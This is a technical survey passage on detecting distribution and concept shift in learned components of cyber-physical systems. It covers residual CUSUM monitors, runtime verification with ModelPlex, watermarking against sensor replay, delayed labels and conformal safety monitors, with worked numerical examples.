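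A separate CUSUM for each action could detect a shift sooner when it affects only one action. Suppose the main engine fires at random in a quarter of steps and its residuals shift by one standard deviation. With the standard settings, a single CUSUM over all steps takes roughly 100 steps to detect this, because most residuals are still normal. A CUSUM that uses only the main engine's residuals needs about ten of them, or 42 steps. Running one for every action does not increase false alarms, because each one updates only when the spacecraft takes that action.

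Detection also depends on the size of the shift. In the main test, every change in the spacecraft's state became 2.2 times as large, and the transition model's AUROC was 0.927. When the changes were only 15% larger, the AUROC was 0.608.

Mittag and colleagues also identify a flaw in a common way of evaluating such tests, which compares time steps before and after a disturbance in the same run. Many detection scores rise towards the end of a normal run, so a detector can do well on this comparison just because its score rises with time. One detector had an AUROC of 0.901 on this comparison but only 0.539 when they compared disturbed and normal runs at the same time steps. Danesh and Fern compared time points within the same run, so this effect may have influenced their figures.

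### Tests on real machines

#### A crane

In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) tested residual monitoring on 240 runs of a real robotic crane with human operators. Nothing was wrong in 80 of the runs. In 40, something struck the load or its cable, and in the other 120, one of the three motors ran at 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its normal speed.

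AWARE uses two networks. One estimates the crane's hidden properties, such as the strength of each motor, from the last 64 states and actions. The other predicts the next state. Both were trained in a simulation that varied motor strength between 50% and 150% of normal. Ten fault-free runs on the real crane then showed which estimates and prediction errors are normal.

During monitoring, the prediction network always uses the property values of normal motors. If it used the latest estimate, it would adapt to a weak motor, and the prediction error would shrink even though the fault remained. The estimated properties were best for detecting moderate motor faults, and the prediction error was best for detecting collisions and severe faults outside the range of the simulation.

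The researchers measured performance by average precision, which is high when a monitor can find most faults with few false alarms. A random signal scored 0.17.

| Method | Motion capture and onboard sensors | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| AWARE | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Best other method | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Statistical check of individual states and actions | 0.40 | 0.22 |

AWARE's advantage was small with precise measurements but large with noisy ones. Using only camera data, it identified the faulty motor in 88% of cases. The estimates took about 80 steps, or four seconds, to settle after a fault began. This is good evidence that a monitor can detect changed dynamics on a real machine, though it comes from a single crane. The cameras measured the crane's motion, so the test did not examine errors in a perception network.

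#### A model car

Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, used residuals to decide when a robot should retrain itself. Their network predicts the next 15 observations and rewards (the reward measures how well the robot performs its task). The monitor averages the observation and reward prediction errors separately and raises an alarm when either average is more than three standard deviations from its recent mean.

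In simulation, the monitor quickly detected a damaged joint in a walking figure and three weakened motors in a four-legged robot. It also responded when the researchers moved a controller from simulation to a physical one-tenth-scale car.

They then put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce friction. The car sometimes spun in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average error across all observations barely changed. The error in predicting how fast the car turned rose sharply, but averaging it with the other errors masked the increase. With ten independent residuals of equal spread, a shift of three standard deviations in one of them moves the average by only 0.95 of its own standard deviation. A separate CUSUM for each variable would avoid this, although each would need a higher threshold to keep the total number of false alarms the same.

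Comparing errors with their recent mean may also hide slow wear, because the mean rises along with them. A fixed baseline from before deployment would not have this problem.

### Comparing the system with a proved model

Engineers can sometimes prove that a controller is safe, but only for a mathematical model of the system. As *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out, proving a model of a bouncing ball safe and then renaming the model "car" does not make any real car safer. *ModelPlex*, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, checks during operation whether the real system still behaves as the model allows.

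*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, describes the method's two steps. Before deployment, engineers prove that every state the model can reach from an acceptable starting state is safe. During operation, a monitor checks whether the model allows a transition from one measured state to another. If it does, the proof also covers the second state. Engineers derive the monitor's formula from the model by a proof, so the formula is known to be correct.

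Suppose the model assumes that full braking slows a car by at least 6 m/s². From 20 m/s, the car should stop within 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m. With worn brakes that give only 5 m/s², it needs 40 m, so the proof no longer applies. The monitor can detect this after one frame, because the car's speed is 19.75 m/s, above the model's maximum of 19.70 m/s.

Sensor error can hide a violation over a single frame. If each speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.03 m/s, the measured fall of 0.25 m/s could be a true fall of 0.31 m/s, which the model allows. After ten frames, the model requires a fall of at least 3.0 m/s, but the measured fall is 2.5 m/s, with an error of at most 0.06 m/s, so the violation is certain. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors give only partial information about their state.

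Unlike a CUSUM, the ModelPlex monitor ignores changes within the model's limits. If wear reduces braking from 8 to 7 m/s², a CUSUM would eventually raise an alarm, but ModelPlex would not, because the proof still holds. The monitor's guarantee also depends on correct measurements. A camera network that always overestimates the distance by 5 m still produces a plausible sequence of distances, so the monitor may accept them even when the car is too close.

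### Testing for replayed sensor data

An attacker can break the link between sensor readings and the true state. In a *replay attack*, the attacker records sensor data during normal operation and later feeds it to the controller in place of the real readings. According to *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020), the attack requires no detailed knowledge of the system. If the system runs steadily, the old readings look just like new ones, so a monitor that checks only the readings cannot detect the attack.

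*Physical watermarking* adds a small random signal to the control commands. Replayed sensor readings reflect an old signal instead of the current one. Suppose the signal moves each reading up or down by half a standard deviation of the sensor noise. The monitor subtracts the reading it would expect without the signal, reverses the sign of the result whenever the current signal pointed down, and averages over time. The average is 0.5 standard deviations for real data and zero for replayed data. After 100 independent readings, its standard error is about 0.1 standard deviations, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

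A stronger watermark speeds up detection but disturbs the system more. In this example, doubling the signal cuts the number of readings needed to about a quarter. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) calculates the best compromise between detection and control performance. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) does so for linear systems with unknown parameters. Its algorithm learns the parameters during operation, and the paper proves that the resulting watermark converges to the best one. Adding the watermark only periodically also reduces the disturbance.

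These papers concern attacks, but small test signals could also reveal wear. A residual monitor gets no data about the brakes until someone uses them. A car could apply them briefly and gently at a safe moment and compare the response with the prediction, which could reveal wear before an emergency.

### Other causes of a large residual

A changed system soon visits different states. With weaker brakes, for example, a car is faster than usual when it gets close to an obstacle. The prediction model may have little training data for such states, which adds to the errors caused by the changed dynamics. Input-only monitors can then also detect the change, sometimes faster. In Mittag and colleagues' test with changed dynamics at every step, a detector based on statistics of recent readings had an AUROC of 0.899, nearly as high as the transition model's, and raised an alarm after 27 steps, compared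 with 297 for the transition model. To check whether the dynamics themselves have changed, an engineer can compare residuals only in states and actions that were common before.

A noisier sensor could also look like a change in the dynamics. In an example from Bourazas, a one-sided CUSUM normally raises a false alarm every 200 steps. If the standard deviation of the residuals doubles while their average stays the same, it raises an alarm after about 15 steps.

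A poor prediction model causes extra false alarms because its errors tend to persist from one step to the next. If the correlation between neighbouring values is 0.5, the same CUSUM raises a false alarm every 38 steps instead of every 200. A model that predicts this persistence leaves nearly independent residuals, which removes the extra false alarms.

Conditions that are new but harmless have a similar effect. Beddow and colleagues acknowledge that AWARE may raise false alarms when a machine starts operating under different normal conditions, such as a mobile robot on new terrain. Further measurements can help to identify the cause, as in the case of a car that slows less than predicted:

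| Cause | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Worn brakes | The car responds normally when it accelerates or coasts |
| Heavier load | The car also accelerates more slowly than predicted |
| Downhill road | The residual is present even without braking, and a tilt sensor confirms the slope |
| Speed sensor that reads too low | Satellite positioning or radar gives a higher speed |
| Poor prediction model | The same errors appear in similar situations from before deployment |

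For some components, the system's next state does not show whether a prediction was correct. The gearbox classifier, for example, identifies types of damage, and the next vibration measurement does not show whether it identified the right one. Someone may have to open the gearbox to find out.

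## What can be done when true outputs are late or scarce?

True outputs may arrive late, exist for only a few examples, or be wrong. When they are scarce, engineers can choose carefully which inputs to label and also use unlabelled inputs. Delay is harder to overcome because a monitor cannot detect a pure concept shift until it receives true outputs from after the shift.

These obstacles hardly affect a residual monitor, which receives the next state one frame later. But all three affect the gearbox classifier, because mechanics open only a few gearboxes, sometimes months after the prediction, and may overlook a small crack.

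### What scarcity costs

Suppose a component is wrong on 5% of images, and a shift raises this to 15%. An engineer checks n random images and wants a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the shift. The usual approximation is

n = ((1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

where p₀ and p₁ are the error rates before and after. This gives 44 labels. An exact calculation gives 52, with an alarm at six or more errors.

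At 20 frames per second and one label per 100 frames, a label comes every five seconds, so 44 labels take 220 seconds. A car at 97 km/h covers about 6 km in that time, and more if the labels are delayed. Smaller shifts need far more labels. A rise from 5% to 10% takes 150 labels to detect, and a rise from 5% to 7.5% takes 539.

These figures assume independent examples and a single test at a planned time. If only one frame is used per drive to keep the examples independent, 44 labels take 44 drives. For continuous outputs, recording the size of each error can reduce the number of labels needed, since an error of 20 m is much stronger evidence than one just over the limit.

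### What wrong labels cost

If a share u of the labels is wrong, independently of the component's own errors, a two-class component with an error rate of e appears to have an error rate of

u + e(1 − 2u)

When 10% of the labels are wrong, the rise in error rate from 5% to 15% looks like a rise from 14% to 22%. Detecting it then takes 133 labels instead of 44.

A change in label quality can also look like a shift. If the labels were perfect and 11% of them become wrong, a component whose error rate is still 5% appears to have an error rate of 15%. Having a second person check a random sample of the labels would help tell the two cases apart.

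### What delay costs

If labels arrive a week late, so do the alarms based on them. Some delays are much shorter. For example, once a car has stopped behind a stationary vehicle, it can measure the remaining gap and add the distance it travelled after each image to get the true distance for that image. These labels arrive too late to help with this stop, but the car can use them before the next one.

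Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, measured the effect of longer delays on a mental-health classifier, not a physical system. The classifier uses technology workers' survey answers to predict whether a person has sought treatment. The researchers fitted a causal model to the answers, then gradually weakened the link between reporting that mental health interferes with work and seeking treatment. The inputs kept their distribution, so this was a pure concept shift. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to 0.69.

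The input tests gave no useful warning. One, based on reconstruction error, never raised an alarm. Another, which compared the distribution of each input with the original, passed its threshold at 14 of the 21 steps, starting before the precision fell. Lafrance and colleagues attribute these results to sampling noise. The shift cannot have caused them because it did not affect the inputs.

A detector with access to labels raised an alarm when precision was more than five percentage points below its starting value. Each step covered 500 predictions, or about 1.7 days.

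| Label delay | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | Step 6 |
| One week | Step 10 |
| One month | None by step 20 |
| One year | None by step 20 |

The missing alarms are partly due to the length of the run. With a delay of one month, or 18 steps, the alarm would have come at step 24. The alarm at step 6 may have been partly chance. With roughly 270 positive predictions per step, the difference in precision between two steps has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Precision also rose back above the alarm level for the next three steps.

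Fraud data show the same pattern. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of label-free indicators detected covariate shift in every monitoring window but missed concept shift when the input distribution P(x) stayed the same.

Some monitors estimate accuracy from the component's confidence until labels arrive. If the component's probabilities are reliable and average 95%, about 95% of its predictions should be correct. Solozobov points out that this fails under concept shift, because the probabilities become unreliable. If the input distribution doesn't change, the estimate stays at 95% no matter how many predictions are wrong.

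Engineers can prepare for the delay by simulating possible shifts before deployment. In Lafrance and colleagues' simulation, precision fell below 0.7 when the link had weakened by about 35%, with a 95% interval of 21% to 44%. Of the five most influential inputs, which were the ones they tested, only this one caused precision to fall that far. A similar simulation of a braking system could show which changes are dangerous enough to justify regular physical checks.

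### Which examples to label

The safest way to choose which examples to label is at random. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) explains that if the chance of getting a label depends on neither the input nor the prediction, the labelled examples are a smaller but representative sample of the whole stream.

Using the predictions to choose which outputs to check can be misleading. Suppose 100 of 1,000 gearboxes are damaged, and the classifier flags 60 of these and 20 healthy ones. A workshop opens all 80 flagged gearboxes and a random 5% of the other 920, and finds two more damaged ones. The classifier seems to have recognised 60 of 62 damaged gearboxes, or 97%, but it recognised only 60 of the 100, or 60%.

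*Inverse-propensity weighting* corrects this by weighting each labelled example by the inverse of its chance of being labelled. Each damaged gearbox from the random 5% counts as 20, which gives 60/(60 + 40) = 60%. But the estimate is noisy, and would have been 75% if the workshop had found one such gearbox instead of two.

#### Asking for labels after a warning

*Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) proposed an early way to reduce the number of labels needed. In one version, an input-only test monitors the classifier's uncertainty. When average uncertainty rises significantly, the system checks for a false alarm by requesting labels for equal numbers of examples from before and after the suspected change. It trains a classifier on each half, tests it on the other, and compares the errors with those for randomly shuffled halves.

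Yu and colleagues recognise that the method cannot confirm a shift that the input-only test misses. It therefore detects a pure concept shift no more often than that test raises false alarms. Labelling some examples at random, even when the test gives no warning, would allow the method to detect shifts that the test misses. The experiments covered data-stream classification, not cyber-physical systems.

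#### Labelling one example per cluster

CDSeer, which Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Time to Retrain?*, requests labels whether or not the inputs have changed:

1. It groups the latest inputs, 1,000 by default, into clusters of similar examples.
2. It asks an expert to label one example from each cluster, at most 1% of the total. The expert may skip some or choose an easier example from the same cluster.
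3. It spreads the most recent labels, 15 by default, to similar unlabelled examples.
4. It trains an "inspector" model on the result.
5. It raises an alarm when the inspector and the component disagree more often than before.

The design resembles STUDD's student and teacher, but the inspector learns from new true labels, so it can detect a pure concept shift.

Pham and colleagues tested CDSeer on network traffic from routers at Ericsson, where equipment upgrades had twice changed the relation between traffic measurements and congestion. CDSeer found both changes in all five runs using labels for 0.6% of the data, and 71% of its alarms were correct. An earlier method, ECHO, also found both changes, but it used labels for 48% of the data, and only 14% of its alarms were correct. On an artificial stream with two concept shifts, CDSeer found 80% of the shifts, but about half of its alarms were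 false.

When an expert's label for one example is applied to the rest of its cluster, some of those labels may be wrong, because similar inputs do not always have the same true output. If a shift affects only a few examples in a cluster, the expert may label an unaffected one, and the inspector will learn the old relation for all of them. The clustering also compares images pixel by pixel, which limits them to 28 by 28 pixels. The evaluation used router traffic and public datasets but no cyber-physical system.

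### Betting on unlabelled inputs

A system usually collects many more inputs than labels. The sequential test in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* uses both. In each round it receives a small labelled batch and a larger batch of inputs without labels. It trains a model on the labelled batch, predicts labels ŷ_i of 0 or 1 for the other inputs, and computes a score:

K = Σ exp(γ ŷ_i)

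The score grows with the number of predicted ones, and γ sets by how much. The test then draws M datasets of the same size from the old distribution, repeats the procedure on each, and multiplies its capital by

e = (M + 1) K₀ / (K₀ + K₁ + … + K_M)

where K₀ is the score of the new data.

Suppose y is 1 when a car takes too long to stop. With γ = 1, the new model predicts y = 1 for four of ten unlabelled inputs, so K₀ = 6 + 4 × 2.72 = 16.9. Three old datasets have one, two and one such predictions, which give scores of 11.7, 13.4 and 11.7. The multiplier is 4 × 16.9/53.7 = 1.26, so the capital grows by 26%. At that rate it would pass a threshold of 20 in the 14th round.

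If nothing has changed, each of the four datasets is equally likely to be the new one. The four possible multipliers always average 1, so the bet is fair and Ville's inequality applies. This holds even if the model predicts badly.

The unlabelled inputs contain no information about a pure concept shift, but they make the labels more useful. For example, a batch of 15 labelled stops may by chance include unusually many at high speed. Applying the model to a larger set of inputs reduces the effect of this imbalance.

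The test checks whether the whole dataset comes from the old distribution, so, like an ordinary two-sample test on pairs (x, y), it is a valid test for concept shift only if P(x) stays the same. Otherwise, a change in the inputs alone, such as faster driving, could make the capital grow.

The paper proves a result about power only for binary x and y. If P(y=1|x) rises for at least one value of x and falls for none, the expected multiplier is greater than 1. This does not guarantee a quick alarm, or even steady growth in the capital. For example, a bet that multiplies the capital by 1.8 or 0.3 with equal probability has an average multiplier of 1.05, but a win followed by a loss leaves 54% of the capital. The paper leaves the growth rate and detection delay to future work.

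The condition that P(y=1|x) does not fall for any x is also important. When the valve sensor's wiring is reversed, P(y=1|x) rises for one reading and falls for the other, and the expected share of predicted ones stays at one half. The engineer could instead set y=1 when the component is wrong. P(y=1|x) is then the component's error rate, which rises from 20% to 80% for both readings and so meets the condition.

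In simulated concept shifts with 15 labelled and 135 unlabelled examples per round, the test detected the change more often than the alternatives, including another method that uses unlabelled data. It also did well in comparing the accuracy of two language models on mathematics questions. None of the paper's experiments used a cyber-physical system, and applying the test to camera images would take a lot of computation because it trains a new model on every batch, including the old datasets. Most of the experiments used 128 old datasets per round.

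The test also needs plenty of old data. If the engineer has to estimate the old distribution, the false-alarm probability can rise by up to the total-variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of all the data so far. This distance can grow as data accumulate, so a long run needs a very accurate estimate.

### Estimating performance before the labels arrive

Prati and de Faria describe late and missing labels with one formula. The label of example k is available at time t if

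O_k(t) = 1[k + Δ_k ≤ t] × A_k

equals 1. Here Δ_k is the delay, and A_k is 1 if anyone ever supplies the label and 0 if not. The bracketed term is 1 once the delay has passed and 0 before.

Until a label arrives, the method uses the component's probabilities instead, corrected using the labels received so far. If the corrected probability of a chipped tooth is 0.9, a prediction of "chipped tooth" counts as 0.9 correct and 0.1 wrong. When the label arrives, the method replaces these fractions with the actual result.

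Prati and de Faria tested this on real card transactions, with simulated rules for which ones received labels. Transactions that the classifier flagged as fraud had only a 10% chance of receiving a label. Estimates based only on the available labels put the share of frauds recognised about 43 percentage points too low. Using the stand-in probabilities reduced this error to one point when labels arrived immediately, but only to 14 points when they were late.

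This approach does not detect a new concept shift any sooner. Suppose each label arrives 500 predictions late and the component's accuracy suddenly falls from 95% to 60%. If the input distribution stays the same, the estimated accuracy stays near 95% for the next 500 predictions, because the corrections come from labels that predate the shift. If the delay is longer than the monitor's averaging period, the estimate never includes a true label from that period.

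### Detecting a change and explaining it

Once labels arrive, a fall in accuracy may have a harmless explanation. A classifier that recognises healthy gearboxes better than damaged ones becomes less accurate when damage becomes more common, even if each condition looks the same as before. Prati and de Faria therefore use different quantities to detect a change and to explain it.

For detection, they monitor *recall*, the share of damaged gearboxes that the classifier labels as damaged, and *specificity*, the share of healthy ones that it labels as healthy. Neither depends on how common damage is. To explain a change in a measure such as accuracy, they divide the change into a part due to recall and specificity and a part due to the mix of classes.

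Suppose recall stays at 0.80, specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90, and the share of damaged gearboxes rises from 10% to 30%. Accuracy falls from 93.5% to 87%, a loss of 6.5 points. Using the average of the old and new values for whatever is held constant:

- The fall in specificity accounts for (1 − 0.20) × 0.05 = 0.04, or 4 points.
- The change in the mix accounts for (0.925 − 0.80) × 0.20 = 0.025, or 2.5 points.

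The two parts add up exactly for accuracy. For measures that are not linear in this way, the split is approximate.

Using the explanation itself as an alarm works less well than monitoring recall and specificity separately, because changes in the two can cancel out. In simulations with thresholds set for false alarms in 5% of runs, a label shift raised the false-alarm rate of the explanation-based alarm by 5.5 percentage points on average, but did not raise that of the detector based on recall and specificity. This detector found 86% of sudden 0.2 drops in specificity but only 53% of equal drops in recall, which is measured on examples of the rarer class. In shorter runs, detection of a drop in recall rose from 19% with about 25 such examples after the change to 85% with about 250.

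The method separates label shift from other changes, but it does not isolate concept shift, because recall and specificity depend on P(x|y), which heavier rain also changes. Prati and de Faria call this part of a change "concept drift", so their term is broader than concept shift as defined here.

Tests of the explanations used simulated streams and streams built from real records, but only with two classes and every label available, so it is not known how well the explanations work when labels are late or missing. The real data covered electricity prices, flights, card payments, network attacks and forest types, and none of the tests involved a cyber-physical system. The results for electricity and flights suggest that such a test would be difficult. When the records stayed in their original order, thresholds set on shuffled data led to false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs. Thresholds set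 on ordered data removed these false alarms, but the detector then missed almost all of the deliberately introduced changes.

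## Should a monitor look for the shift or for the harm it causes?

A monitor that must prevent an accident in the next few seconds should look for the danger itself, because many shifts are harmless. Engineers deciding what to repair also need a monitor that shows what has changed. Neither monitor can replace the other, because the relation between inputs and true outputs can change without causing more errors, and errors can also increase for other reasons.

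### The case for monitoring safety directly

Most shift monitors, including those for covariate shift, support an approach that Lin and Lee call *detect and abstain*, in which the learned component stops making decisions when the monitor finds a shift. They object that this causes needless alarms, and that similar overcaution in medical monitors has led to alarm fatigue, which endangers patients. Abstaining is also a poor option for a driverless car, which still has to steer and brake. Lin and Lee propose *monitor and recover* instead. The monitor checks the safety of the whole system, and a separate method tries to correct unusual inputs so that the component can keep working.

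Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, had similarly argued that a monitor for a single component should be judged by whether it discards wrong predictions. In their experiments, comparing monitors by how well they recognised unusual inputs did not show which was best at catching errors.

A concept shift can be harmless. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) simulated a cart that balances a pole, and varied gravity and the pole's length and mass. These changes to the dynamics are concept shifts. In many settings the cart moved very differently from how it moved in training, yet the pole stayed within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stayed on its track. However, each run lasted at most 20 steps, and the controller tended to fail under stronger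 gravity and for some pole lengths.

### How the safety monitor works

The monitor that Lin and colleagues built for simulated cars has four parts:

1. A neural network predicts the car's next five states, such as its position and speed, from the last five.
2. The monitor checks the predicted path against a rule in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. Here the rule is that the car must stay more than c metres from every obstacle. The *robustness* is the smallest predicted distance minus c, so a negative value means a violation.
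3. *Adaptive conformal prediction* sets a safety margin C_t from the amounts by which earlier predictions overestimated the robustness. The alarm sounds if the predicted robustness is below C_t.
4. *Incremental learning* improves the predictions. The monitor saves cases that it predicted badly, and training on groups of similar cases produces extra predictors. While the car drives, the monitor uses the predictor that best matches its recent movement.

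Suppose the car must stay at least c = 0.3 m from any wall, and its closest predicted distance over the next five steps is 0.5 m. The predicted robustness is then 0.2 m. If 90% of earlier predictions overestimated the robustness by at most 0.25 m, the margin is 0.25 m. The alarm sounds because this margin is larger than the predicted robustness.

The margin adapts according to

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

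Here δ is the allowed share of steps on which the margin is too small, which Lin and colleagues set to 10%, and γ is 0.005. The margin covers a share 1 − δ_t of past errors. If the latest margin was too small, e_t is 1 and δ_t falls by 0.0045, for example from 0.1 to 0.0955, which widens the next margin. Otherwise e_t is 0 and δ_t rises by 0.0005. One failure therefore cancels nine successes, which keeps the long-run failure rate near 10%. The monitor can check whether a margin was large enough only five steps later, when data on how close the car came are available.

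This guarantee doesn't require exchangeable data and holds under any shift, but it covers only the average over a run. With these settings, the average probability that the margin is large enough is at least 0.9 − 21/T over T steps, which is 79.5% for 200 steps. Failures can also cluster where they matter most. In the experiments, the share of safe moments dropped suddenly at difficult places such as sharp corners.

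### Results for two racing cars

In the first case study, a simulated one-tenth-scale car used 21 laser distance readings to steer around a square corridor 1.5 m wide. Lin and colleagues removed some of the readings or added noise to them. In the second, a simulated race car shared the track with up to five other vehicles, although its controller had been trained with only one.

The table shows the most severe shift of each type. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

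| Method | Recall: 5 readings missing | Recall: noise | Recall: up to 5 vehicles | Precision: 5 readings missing | Precision: noise | Precision: up to 5 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a margin | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Robust conformal prediction | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Adaptive margin | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
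| Adaptive margin and incremental learning | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

The full monitor found nearly all violations and raised the alarm 4.8 to 4.9 steps ahead on average, out of a possible five. Robust conformal prediction, an earlier method, tolerates only limited shifts. At this confidence level, it requires the total-variation distance between old and new prediction errors to be below 0.1, but the distance was at least 0.14 even in normal conditions.

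Higher recall came with more false alarms. With up to five other vehicles, about four in ten alarms were false. In normal conditions, the adaptive margin raised recall in the corridor from 0.40 to 0.90 but lowered precision from 0.93 to 0.56. Incremental learning helps only after the monitor has collected cases from the new conditions and trained on them. The first time a car loses five laser readings, recall is 0.56, so the monitor would miss nearly half of the violations.

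The most restrictive assumption is that the monitor receives the map, the car's state and the positions of all obstacles without error. The missing laser readings affected only the controller, while the monitor still received exact positions. In the braking example, the distance measurement is wrong, so a monitor that relied on the same camera network could miss the danger, as with ModelPlex. It would need another source of distance measurements, such as radar.

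Lin and Lee describe SuperStAR, a recovery method that applies a sequence of image corrections, such as removing noise or adjusting contrast. A program trained by reinforcement learning chooses the corrections that bring the images closer to the training distribution. This partly restored the accuracy of image classifiers in changed weather and on corrupted images. SuperStAR cannot repair a pure concept shift, because the inputs already match the training distribution.

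### When the harm is a wrong prediction

The harm from a gearbox classifier has to be measured by its errors, because there is no collision to predict. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when the average loss is too far above normal, as Podkopaev and Ramdas's does. This monitor needs fewer true labels than theirs because a second model supplies provisional ones.

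Suppose the classifier disagrees with the provisional labels on 8% of 1,000 new recordings. Mechanics inspect the gearboxes for another 50 recordings and find that the classifier was wrong on 14% of them, although it disagreed with the provisional labels on only 10%. Adding the difference to the 8% gives an estimated error rate of 8 + (14 − 10) = 12%. The limit on false alarms holds no matter how poor the provisional labels are. After a pure concept shift, though, only the mechanics' inspections reveal the change.

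A monitor without true labels can only estimate harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests one such monitor, CALD, on models for tabular data. CALD raised no alarm when the inputs moved slightly in a harmless direction, but it raised false alarms when they moved further in that direction. The paper describes these false alarms as a realistic limit for a monitor without labels.

### The case for identifying the shift

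A safety monitor may warn too late. For example, a car with worn brakes might need 40 m to stop from 20 m/s instead of 33.3 m. No violation occurs as long as the driver starts braking 60 m from every obstacle. But if a pedestrian steps out 35 m ahead, the car hits them at about 7 m/s, whereas with good brakes it would have stopped in time. An alarm at that moment would not prevent the collision. A residual monitor could have detected the wear during an earlier stop.

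The kind of shift also determines the repair. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide an increase in loss into three parts:

(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

P is the old distribution, Q is the new one, and S is a mix of inputs that are common in both. R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the average losses at input x before and after the shift. The middle part compares losses on the same inputs, so it measures the effect of the changed relation. The other two parts measure the effect of the changed inputs.

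In this made-up example, a car with a stopping-distance predictor moves from mostly town driving to mostly motorways, and its brakes wear:

| Speeds | Share before | Share after | Share in S | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 80% | 20% | 50% | 1 m | 2 m |
| Motorway | 20% | 80% | 50% | 3 m | 5 m |

The average error rises by 3.0 m, from 1.4 to 4.4 m. The three parts of this increase are 0.6, 1.5 and 0.9 m, and the changed relation accounts for the 1.5 m, or half of the total.

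For the part due to the inputs, engineers can retrain the predictor with more weight on old motorway data, or collect more examples of speeds that used to be rare. The part due to the worn brakes requires new labelled stops or an additional input, such as a wear sensor, because old data cannot show how worn brakes behave. Because the system is physical, engineers can also replace the brakes. Retraining the predictor would make its forecasts correct again but leave the car with longer stops.

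### Finding the inputs behind a changed relation

SGShift, from Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, makes the diagnosis more specific. It keeps the old model h(x) and uses new labelled data to learn a correction:

new prediction = h(x) + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δ_p x_p

Training penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets most of them to zero. The inputs with nonzero coefficients are those that best explain the change. Suppose a stopping-distance predictor uses speed, pedal pressure and brake temperature. If new brake pads lose more grip when hot, SGShift might correct only for temperature, and the engineer would know to investigate how heat affects the brakes.

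A coefficient can also appear because the old model was already wrong. One variant, SGShift-A, therefore learns one correction shared by the old and new data and another for the new data alone. SGShift-K instead adds a fake copy of each input, which has the same correlations with the other inputs but no further information about the output. SGShift-K selects an input only if that input is clearly more useful than its copy.

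Lyu and colleagues tested these methods on three hospital datasets after changing the effect of known inputs. When only a few inputs had changed, SGShift-K ranked them with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.99, compared with 0.64 to 0.83 for the three alternatives. In one dataset, at a false-positive rate of 5%, it found more than half of the changed inputs with 100 new labelled examples and more than 85% with 500. A version with a formal limit on false discoveries was less sensitive and found only 21% of the changed inputs in the hardest setting.

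On the original hospital data, corrections based on less than a third of the inputs recovered 90% of the lost performance. Reweighting to correct for covariate shift recovered at most 15%, and sometimes made the model worse. This supports matching the repair to the shift, although Lyu and colleagues suspect that reweighting was also limited by a lack of data. In another test, on income data from different US states, they found 87 cases in which a model performed worse in a new state. SGShift could correct all of them with less than half of the inputs.

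In one case, after the Omicron variant of Covid-19 arrived, the largest correction reduced the weight of respiratory failure in predicting hospital admission, plausibly because Omicron affected the lungs less, as other evidence suggests. But the method finds inputs that improve predictions, and those inputs may not have caused the change. It also needs labels from after the shift. Lyu and colleagues leave images to future work, and none of their tests used a cyber-physical system.

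### How loss and shift come apart

Some engineers treat a rising error rate as evidence of concept shift. In *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023), Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues prove that, for almost any class of yes-or-no classifiers of limited complexity, the error rate can rise without a concept shift and may not rise when one occurs. Their theorem concerns the best model in the class, so choosing a better model of the same type does not solve the problem.

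The relation between inputs and labels can change while the loss stays the same. For example, a gearbox classifier receives vibration and oil temperature, but it ignores the temperature and reports damage whenever the vibration is strong. Of all strong vibrations, 10% occur with cold oil and 10% with hot oil. At first, only those with cold oil come from healthy gearboxes. After a change of oil type, only those with hot oil do. The classifier is wrong about 10% of strong vibrations both before and after the change. The harm may come later. If summer weather raises the share with hot oil to 40%, the classifier will be wrong about 40% of strong vibrations.

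The proof shows that such cases must exist because simple models have too few ways to respond. Suppose a classifier reports damage above some threshold, and there are eight equally common vibration levels. It has nine possible thresholds and can be wrong on zero to eight levels, so there are at most 81 combinations of threshold and error count. But there are 256 ways to label the eight levels "healthy" or "damaged". Some labelings must therefore share the same best threshold and number of errors, and the loss cannot reveal a switch between them.

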